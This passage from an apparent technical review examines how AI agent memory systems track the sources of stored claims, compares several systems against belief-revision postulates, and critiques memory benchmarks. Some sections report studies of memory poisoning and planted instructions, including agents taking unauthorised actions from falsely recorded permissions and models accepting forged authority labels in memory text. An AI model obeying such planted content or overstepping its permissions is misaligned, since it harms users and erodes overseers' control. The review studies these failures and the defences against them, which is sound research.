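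If no parent is above the threshold, MemLineage labels the new entry as trusted. This choice is questionable because it lets a claim exceed its trust ceiling when the system has lost track of where the claim came from. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge the risk and note that developers can make "untrusted" the default if they accept more false alarms. "Untrusted" seems the better default for an agent that can delete files or switch off servers.

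Smaller units could reduce the false alarms. *LMLineage* (2026) tracks origins sentence by sentence and gives each source a share. In one recorded session, it attributed 72% of a sentence to the user's input and 28% to the model's own knowledge. These shares help trace a mistake, but they would be a poor way to weight trust. Suppose the user supplied all of "The database is on the new server" except the word "new", which came from a stranger. The stranger's share would be small, but that word determines which server the sentence refers to.

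### When the lowest origin is the wrong ceiling

Giving a claim the trust level of its least trusted source works well when the agent copied or paraphrased the claim. It works less well for conclusions that combine several sources, and it can set trust too high or too low.

A ceiling set by the least certain premise can be too high. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the database has moved and, independently, 80% sure that nothing else uses the old server. If it needs both premises to conclude that switching off the server is safe, they justify only 64% confidence in that conclusion, but the ceiling would allow 80%.

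The limit on trust can also be too low. As in the earlier example with ten servers, two weak but independent sources that agree deserve more trust together than either does alone. A claim that started in a web post also deserves more trust after an administrator has checked it. The agent should record the check as a new report with its own origin, because otherwise trust in the store could only fall.

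The agent therefore needs the links as well as a label calculated from them. The links let it distinguish a conclusion that needs all of its sources from one that any one of them would support on its own, as de Kleer's system does with its sets of assumptions.

### Who applies the label, and who obeys it

Even a correct label is useful only if it changes what the agent does. The experiments described earlier gave very different results, partly because their labels came from different places:

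| Test | Who chose the label | Did it depend on the source? | Unwanted actions without and with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, controlled test | The benchmark, which knew the true source | Yes | 50.3% → 5.8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, complete system | A separate model found the source message, and code turned its sender's role into a label | Yes | 16.9% → 0% |
| Kwon, access to files | The experimenter's code | No, it was always "unverified" | 77% → between 18% and 77%, depending on the model |

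The model that acted on the memory did not choose the memory's label in any of these tests. It did decide how to respond to the label, and the studies differed in how much guidance they gave it. Zhan and colleagues put a policy in the prompt that explained what each label allowed. Kwon added the tag without any instruction about how to respond. The tag cut wrongly granted requests to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5.

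Zhan and colleagues' comparison of two labels, both used with the same policy in the prompt, helps separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of accuracy. A blanket label made models hold back from authorised and unauthorised actions alike, while a label that matched the source made them hold back in the right cases. Kwon's tag couldn't do this because it was the same for true and false memories.

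Zhan and colleagues' labels recorded whether the user had made the claim, and the benchmark used the same test to decide whether the agent should act. A correct label therefore revealed the correct action, an advantage that many real labels lack. The separate model that traced the sources was also very accurate. Its labels matched the reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories and gave too much authority to only 0.6%.

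The copying experiments by Chen and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the question was whether a record was true. Marking where records came from changed the outcome only if the mark was correlated with truth. In their loop, the agent's own answers were right as often as the records it read allowed, so a reader who knew the agent had written a record learned little about whether to believe it. A mark that is equally common on true and false records has a likelihood ratio of 1, no matter who applies it. Singh also found with Nous that labels of origin help an agent judge truth only if some origins are more reliable than others.

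There is good evidence that the memory is often the right place to intervene. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) replayed requests for which an agent's memory wrongly recorded a permission. The agent took an unauthorised action in 99.0% of trials, but in only 1 of 390 when the memory alone was replaced with an exact record of what the history allowed. Repetition of old permissions was one source of such errors. After a permission had been replaced, 0.5% of memories wrongly kept it in force if it was never restated, compared with 17.5% if it was restated twice.

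Correct labels don't guarantee correct behaviour. In Zhan and colleagues' controlled test, six of the seven models took unauthorised actions in at most 1.7% of cases when a bare claim carried the right label, but the seventh, GPT-5.4 mini, did so in 33.1%. A label in the text of a memory is also easy to fake. Kwon tested four false claims of authority, such as that a security audit had confirmed the record, and all five models accepted each one every time. The label should therefore be in a field that only the surrounding software can write.

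That software can also enforce the label. MemLineage lets the agent read an untrusted entry but checks sensitive actions before they run. It can block an action, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace a suspicious detail with one from a trusted record. Ouyang and Hou tested this on six simulated banking tasks that contained planted instructions. Without protection, the agent completed two tasks correctly and carried out the planted instruction in one. With the check, the agent never carried out a planted instruction. It completed four tasks when the software only blocked actions, and five when the software could take the payment details from a trusted bill.

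Limiting actions this way avoids some of the downside that Singh measured, because the agent doesn't have to disbelieve everything it reads from a weak source. If a stranger writes that payroll still runs on the old server, the agent shouldn't change anything based on that message, but the message is a good enough reason to check before switching the server off.

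## How current memory systems compare with the formal requirements

The theory and experiments suggest six things to check in any agent's memory. The table gives a test for each, using the server example.

| Requirement | Test | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the source | Ask who first reported that the database had moved | It can return only the claim |
| It can accept a report partly | Let a doubtful source contradict a stored note | It has to adopt the new claim or throw it away |
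| Rereading is not new evidence | Retrieve Monday's note after Thursday's correction | The old belief comes back |
| It doesn't double-count | Store a message, a note about it and a summary of the note | Confidence rises with each copy |
| It reconsiders dependent beliefs | Withdraw the claim that the database has moved | "It is safe to switch off the old server" stays in use unchecked |
| Old values are recoverable | Retract Thursday's correction | It can't find out what the agent believed before |

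An agent that stores claims without their sources fails the fourth test as well as the first, because it can't tell that three entries came from one message. A system that passes all six tests still needs a way to decide how much to trust each source.

Few people dispute the first requirement. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on AI data infrastructure, attaches a source and a time to every memory. When confidence in a memory falls below a threshold, the agent must look for fresh evidence, much as a web browser checks whether its saved copy of a page is out of date. This works only if the confidence is accurate, because a note that has lost its "I think" looks certain and would never trigger the check.

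### Six memory systems

Mem0 extracts facts from messages, and a language model then decides whether to add each fact or to update or delete an existing memory. Letta grew out of MemGPT, a research system in which the model moves text between its prompt and outside storage. Zep is built on Graphiti, a graph of dated facts. Hindsight stores facts, experiences, summaries and beliefs separately.

The other two systems give provenance a larger role. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system that turns chats and files into a timeline, a graph of people and events, and a set of curated documents. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) presents Provenant Memory, which keeps one current value for each question along with the history behind it.

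The table covers the three requirements on which the systems differ most clearly.

| System | Source | When a new report conflicts with an old one | Old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Lost when a memory changes | A model chooses to add, update or delete | Overwritten or deleted |
| Letta (as MemGPT) | Only in the raw log | Both stay, and the model sorts them out when it reads them | In the log, not marked as outdated |
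| Graphiti/Zep | Link to the original conversation | Dates decide | Kept, with the period in which it held |
| Hindsight | Link from each fact to its source | The newest wins | No record of earlier versions |
| Agent Zero Memory | Type of origin, time and link to the evidence | The new event joins the old one on the timeline | Kept |
| Provenant Memory | Source and time of each observation | A model picks one of six operations, and one of them leaves the conflict open | Kept, with a link from the value that replaced it |

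The entries for the first four systems come from Zhu and Wu and from Qin and Lu, who built competing systems, and they may be out of date because commercial products change often. However, an outside result from the TANGLE benchmark fits the table, with Letta preserving both sides of a conflict more often than Mem0.

Graphiti's use of dates works well when the world has changed but poorly when somebody has made a mistake. Qin and Lu complain that it can't leave a conflict open or reverse a decision. Keeping a dated graph can also require a lot of processing. Zhu and Wu cite an "independent evaluation" in which Zep used more than 600,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to process one long conversation, but the figure comes from Mem0's developers, who compete with Zep.

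Agent Zero Memory's origin label is the most useful feature for dealing with rereading and double counting. It gives each item one of five types of origin, and inferences have a different type from dialogue and documents. An agent that rereads its own guess can therefore see that it was a guess. Without such a label, many models struggle to recognise their own words.

Agent Zero Memory also has a "citation lock". When the agent answers a question, it may cite only items it has opened, and it must decline to answer if it can't support every claim. Zhu and Wu conclude that this design rules out fabrication, but the software can enforce only the first requirement. It can check that the agent opened an item, but deciding whether the item supports the answer takes judgement, and language models often get this wrong, as the audit of cited memories showed. The lock also doesn't help when the item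 itself is false.

Counting confirmations is riskier because several may come from the same source. According to Zhu and Wu, Hindsight strengthens a belief by adjusting a single number, which doesn't record whether three confirmations came from three people or one. Provenant Memory has a similar weakness in principle. When an observation repeats the current value, the system links it to that value and adds one to a support count. The links might reveal that two observations share an origin, but both still add to the count. Qin and Lu didn't use the count to rank memories in their experiments, so this weakness couldn't have affected the rankings.

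Provenant Memory doesn't meet the fifth requirement. Its links connect a value to its evidence, its rivals, the value it replaced and any retraction, but not to other values that depend on it. If the agent withdraws the claim that the database has moved, the conclusion "It is safe to switch off the old server" remains current. PACMI was designed for this problem and passes corrections along stored links.

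### The same conflict in Mem0 and Provenant Memory

Suppose the agent gets a message from its colleague on Monday and a reading from the monitoring tool on Thursday. On Friday, an administrator writes that the reading was wrong.

| Event | Mem0 | Provenant Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the colleague thinks the database has moved | Stores "new server" | Stores "new server" with a link to the message |
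| Thursday: the tool reports the old server | Replaces "new server" with "old server" | Makes "old server" current and marks "new server" as superseded |
| Friday: the administrator retracts the tool's reading | Can delete "old server" but has nothing to put in its place | Revokes "old server" and follows the link back to "new server" |

This assumes that each system's language model chooses the operations shown. Mem0 would also recover if the administrator happened to restate the right answer.

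On Thursday, Provenant Memory can also "contest" the current value, which leaves "new server" in place but flags it and stores "old server" as an alternative. A later message can then resolve the conflict. Qin and Lu give the example of two messages that name different meeting rooms without indicating which takes precedence. Contesting meets the second requirement, but none of the operations includes a measure of reliability. It is up to the model whether a stranger's claim replaces the current value or only contests it.

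Restoring the previous value isn't always right. Suppose the administrator retracts the tool's reading a month later, after the agent has learned that the colleague is often wrong about migrations. Provenant Memory still restores the colleague's claim, because it is the most recent value that the retracted one replaced. Doyle's truth maintenance system would restore the claim only if its justification still held. The database may have moved again during the month, so the agent should check the restored value before acting on it.

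Qin and Lu tested chains of revisions in simulated household tasks. Provenant Memory stayed at 100% accuracy as the number of revisions grew, while a system that worked out the current value at reading time fell to 25%. After a retraction, Provenant Memory recovered the earlier value every time, while an overwriting memory never did. This difference follows from the designs, since overwriting deletes the earlier value.

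On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, the benefit was narrower. Using the links to remove superseded passages cut the rate of outdated answers to questions about changed facts from 19.4% to 10.9%. Overall accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 50.8% for the best competing system, a difference Qin and Lu describe as within noise. However, Provenant Memory used only about a quarter as much text per question.

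A memory system can detect a conflict only if it recognises that two statements answer the same question. If the agent files one report under "database location" and another under "where customer data lives", both values stay current and the system doesn't detect any conflict between them. In one test, the model that extracted facts created 346 entries for what should have been 239 attributes. Provenant Memory looks for entries with similar names and has a model decide whether to merge them, which reduces the problem but makes the store depend on another fallible judgement.

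### Kumiho: tags and immutable revisions

Park (2026) takes the formal theory more seriously than most designers of memory systems do. Park's paper, *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, presents Kumiho and argues that it satisfies the basic AGM postulates, adapted to belief bases, and two postulates designed for bases.

Kumiho represents each subject, such as "database location", as an item. Each item has a series of numbered, immutable revisions. Tags are movable labels that point to revisions. The agent's belief base is the contents of all tagged revisions.

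- To revise by p, Kumiho writes a new revision containing p, links it to the one it supersedes and moves the "current" tag to it.
- To contract by p, it removes the tags from every revision that explicitly contains p. It can also mark the whole item as deprecated, which hides it from ordinary searches.
- To undo a change, it moves the tag back to an earlier revision.

In the server example, revision 1 is "new server" and revision 2 is "old server". The tag moves from the first to the second on Thursday. Because Kumiho records every movement of a tag, an administrator can look up what the agent believed on Tuesday. This design clearly meets the sixth requirement.

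Kumiho also has typed links between revisions. "Derived from" links can lead back to the evidence for a belief, and "depends on" links lead forward to conclusions that may need rechecking. After Thursday's report, a search along the "depends on" links would find "It is safe to switch off the old server" if the agent had recorded the link. The agent must then decide whether to change that conclusion.

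Kumiho satisfies the Success postulate because revising by p always writes p and tags it. It therefore accepts a stranger's message just as it accepts an administrator's, and the agent has to do any screening before revision, as on Gärdenfors's reading of Success.

### Can Kumiho's beliefs contradict each other?

Park represents a simple belief as a triple of item, property and value, for example ⟨database, location, new server⟩. In the logic of the proofs, different triples are independent, so one cannot contradict another. Park uses this to show that revising by a simple belief always leaves the belief base consistent.

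The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because "the database is on the new server" and "the database is on the old server" are also consistent with each other in this logic. Park acknowledges that the logic can't express a rule such as "at most one active preference per topic".

Park states that the agent must find every item that conflicts with the new belief when the input is compound, but in practice it must do this for simple inputs too. If the agent stored the colleague's remark under "database location" and a migration report under "server changes", revising the first item leaves the second tagged, and the agent now holds both claims.

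Independence also causes a problem for Vacuity, which for belief bases requires an agent to keep all its old beliefs if the input is consistent with them. In Park's worked example, a user who preferred warm colours now prefers cool ones. Kumiho moves the tag, and "warm tones" leaves the belief base. If the two triples are consistent, as the proof of Consistency assumes, Vacuity requires Kumiho to keep both. If they contradict each other, as Park's account of a similar case assumes, independence can't guarantee Consistency. Kumiho's behaviour is sensible here, but the proofs of Vacuity and Consistency rely on incompatible assumptions.

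### Recovery and what should replace it

Park deliberately rejects Recovery, the postulate that an agent regains all its original beliefs if it gives up p and then adds it back. Suppose one revision contains the beliefs p, q and r. Contracting by p removes the revision's tag, so all three leave the belief base. Adding p again creates a new revision that contains only p, so q and r stay out. Park argues this is correct because re-adding p is new information, not a request to restore the past. Moving the tag can still restore the old state.

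There are good reasons to reject Recovery, as the case of the novel about Cleopatra showed. But the postulate had a purpose, which was to stop an agent from giving up beliefs needlessly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for belief bases a postulate called Relevance does much the same job. Let X be the belief base. If q is in X but not in X ÷ p, Relevance requires that there be a set X′ such that

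X ÷ p ⊆ X′ ⊆ X, p ∉ Cn(X′) and p ∈ Cn(X′ ∪ {q}).

The agent may discard a belief q only if q helps to imply p. More exactly, there must be a set of the agent's earlier beliefs, including all those it kept, that implies p with q added but not without it.

Park claims that Kumiho satisfies Relevance. Here is a test with a single revision that contains two independent beliefs:

1. The revision contains n, "the database is on the new server", and b, "last night's backup succeeded".
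2. The agent contracts by n. The revision loses its tag, so the agent loses b as well.
3. Relevance now requires a set X′ that doesn't imply n but does once b is added.
4. Since n and b are independent triples, adding b to a set of other triples never implies n. No such X′ exists, so Relevance fails.

Park accepts the crucial point in the proof: "Adding B back does not by itself restore A". Park then treats the two beliefs as sufficiently connected because they were in the same revision, but relevance requires a logical contribution, and being stored together isn't one. Park's version of the postulate also omits the condition that X′ include everything the agent kept, but the proof fails even without that condition. Core-retainment, the other postulate for belief bases, fails for the same reason.

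The bundle that Park uses to show why Recovery should fail is therefore also a counterexample to Relevance. When revisions contain several beliefs, Kumiho satisfies neither Recovery nor Relevance, which both guard against needless loss of beliefs.

Storing one belief per item solves the problem. Contracting by n then removes only n, and X′ can be the set of beliefs that remain, since that set implies n once n is added back. Park mentions this as an option and notes that it simplifies partial updates but requires more items. By default, though, Kumiho replaces the whole revision, so an agent that changes one belief in a bundle has to copy the others into the new revision. If it leaves one out, that belief disappears from the belief base without anyone deciding to give it up.

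A bundle would make more sense if everything in it came from one source, but Kumiho doesn't require this. An agent that bundles beliefs by conversation may put a colleague's guess in the same bundle as a reading from a reliable tool.

Park also ran 49 automated tests of the postulates, including Relevance and Core-retainment, and Kumiho passed them all. The results are useful evidence that the software moves tags as intended, but they don't make a general claim true when a counterexample follows from its own definitions. The paper dates from March 2026, and a September survey, *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), still cites that version.

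Park leaves the two supplementary AGM postulates open. Proving them would require ranking beliefs by how reluctant the agent should be to give them up. Park suggests that preferences might be ranked by recency, facts by the amount of supporting evidence, and inferences by a confidence score. Such a ranking would be a natural place to include source reliability, which the rest of the formal model omits.

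### What the agent reads after a revision

A proof about the belief base wouldn't establish what the agent believes, because the agent acts on search results. Park describes a real case in which an agent stored on 5 February that a user's favourite colour was blue, and the user corrected this to black on 7 February. Kumiho moved the tag correctly, but a later search for "favorite color" returned both revisions and ranked blue first, with a score of 4.70 to black's 3.27.

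By Park's definition, the search shouldn't have returned a revision without a tag. It probably did so because the search filter hides deprecated items, and the item for the user's favourite colour was still in use. The agent's prompt contained an instruction to prefer the newest memory when two conflict, so the final decision depended on the language model following that instruction, which is the rereading problem the system was designed to avoid.

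### Do language models follow the postulates?

These systems leave many decisions to language models, so they depend on how well the models revise beliefs. *AGM-Bench* tests this with 2,400 artificial reasoning problems based on six postulates and on Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. The seven models tested usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent. But they systematically violated Inclusion, which forbids adding beliefs that don't follow from the old beliefs and the new information together. They also changed unrelated beliefs.

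Repeated revision was harder. The models held on to retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two models trained for reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than the others but got worse faster over several revisions. Both date from early 2025, so current models may do much better.

Instructing a model to change its beliefs more readily might reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) points out that a model has to revise its beliefs in response to some information, keep them in response to other information, and ignore some of what it reads. High scores on Success are therefore weak evidence that a model revises its beliefs well, since a model that believed everything it read would also get them.

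*DeltaLogic* tests some small models by asking for a conclusion, making a small change to the premises, and asking again. On 30 problems, Qwen3-1.7B was right 67% of the time before the change and 47% after it. Qwen3-4B fell from 65% to 45%. When the correct answer had changed, both models showed inertia, keeping their original answer, on 60% of problems. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini did better, at 95% before and 85% after. These models are far weaker than those that run most agents today, but the results show that solving a fixed problem and revising the solution are different skills.

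### What memory benchmarks leave out

Most memory benchmarks test whether a system can find something in a long history. *Operative Contexts* argues that they don't test the separate problem of whether the agent can tell which of its memories should guide what it does now.

| Benchmark | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Recall of facts from long conversations | Conflicts between old and new information |
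| LongMemEval | Recall, including facts that a user later updates | Changes that the user only implies |
| STALE | Changes that the user implies, and their effects on other beliefs | Cases where the newer report is wrong |
| BeliefShift | Changes of opinion over several sessions | Who to believe about a shared fact |

High scores on LoCoMo are weak evidence that a system meets the six requirements. Zhu and Wu report that Agent Zero Memory answers 93.6% of its questions correctly, but a system that discarded every source might do as well. Park acknowledges that LoCoMo doesn't require Kumiho to detect contradictions or pass on corrections. The scores are also hard to compare, because Kumiho's 44.7 out of 100 on the main LoCoMo questions measures word overlap with the right answer, not the share of questions answered correctly.

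LoCoMo-Plus, a harder version of LoCoMo, tests recall of memories that share no obvious vocabulary with the question. Park reports that Kumiho answered 93.3% of the questions correctly, while the benchmark's creators got a result in the mid-80s when they tested Kumiho themselves. In 21 of the 27 failures in Park's test, Kumiho retrieved the right memory, but the model that wrote the answer did not use it or added false details.

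Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, found an even larger gap between finding information and using it. Their benchmark contains 400 cases in which new information makes an old memory outdated without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work later asks for advice about a leg they broke playing basketball. The relevant messages are buried in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and each case comes with three questions:

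- A direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work.
- A misleading one assumes that they do and asks for a bicycle maintenance plan.
- A practical one asks for a commuting plan, without mentioning the bicycle or the injury.

The best model answered only 55.2% of the questions in STALE correctly. Models often accepted the outdated assumption in the misleading question, and they struggled when a change in one part of the user's life affected another. Handling such a change is an everyday example of the fifth requirement. Unlike the PACMI tests, STALE doesn't supply the links between memories.

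STALE always treats the later statement as decisive. Both statements come from the same user, and the benchmark has no matching cases in which the old memory should survive, so an agent that distrusted all its old memories would lose few points. Some of the later statements are also weaker evidence than the scoring implies. In one example, a user who seems to live in Portland later reports finding a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. STALE counts this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland. A person on holiday in Arizona could write the same message, so a careful agent should ask whether the user has moved.

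*BeliefShift* contains 2,400 human-annotated histories on subjects such as health, politics, personal values and products. It tests whether an agent stays consistent over time, notices contradictions and changes its view when the evidence warrants it. Much of it concerns what users think, and the user is nearly always the best source on that. The server example is different because the colleague, the tool and the agent's note are all sources on a fact that none of them determines.

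In their tests of PACMI, Wang and colleagues penalised an answer for presenting an outdated memory as current but not for using it to answer a question about the past. A benchmark that penalised every mention of an outdated fact would reward systems for deleting their history.

A benchmark could test the requirements about sources by keeping the wording and order of two conflicting reports fixed and changing only who made them. Zhan and colleagues used this kind of design to test whether agents respect a user's authority. Applied to questions of fact, it would catch both an agent that always believes the latest report and one that never revises its beliefs. The benchmark could then add copies of one report to the store and check that the agent's answer stays the same.
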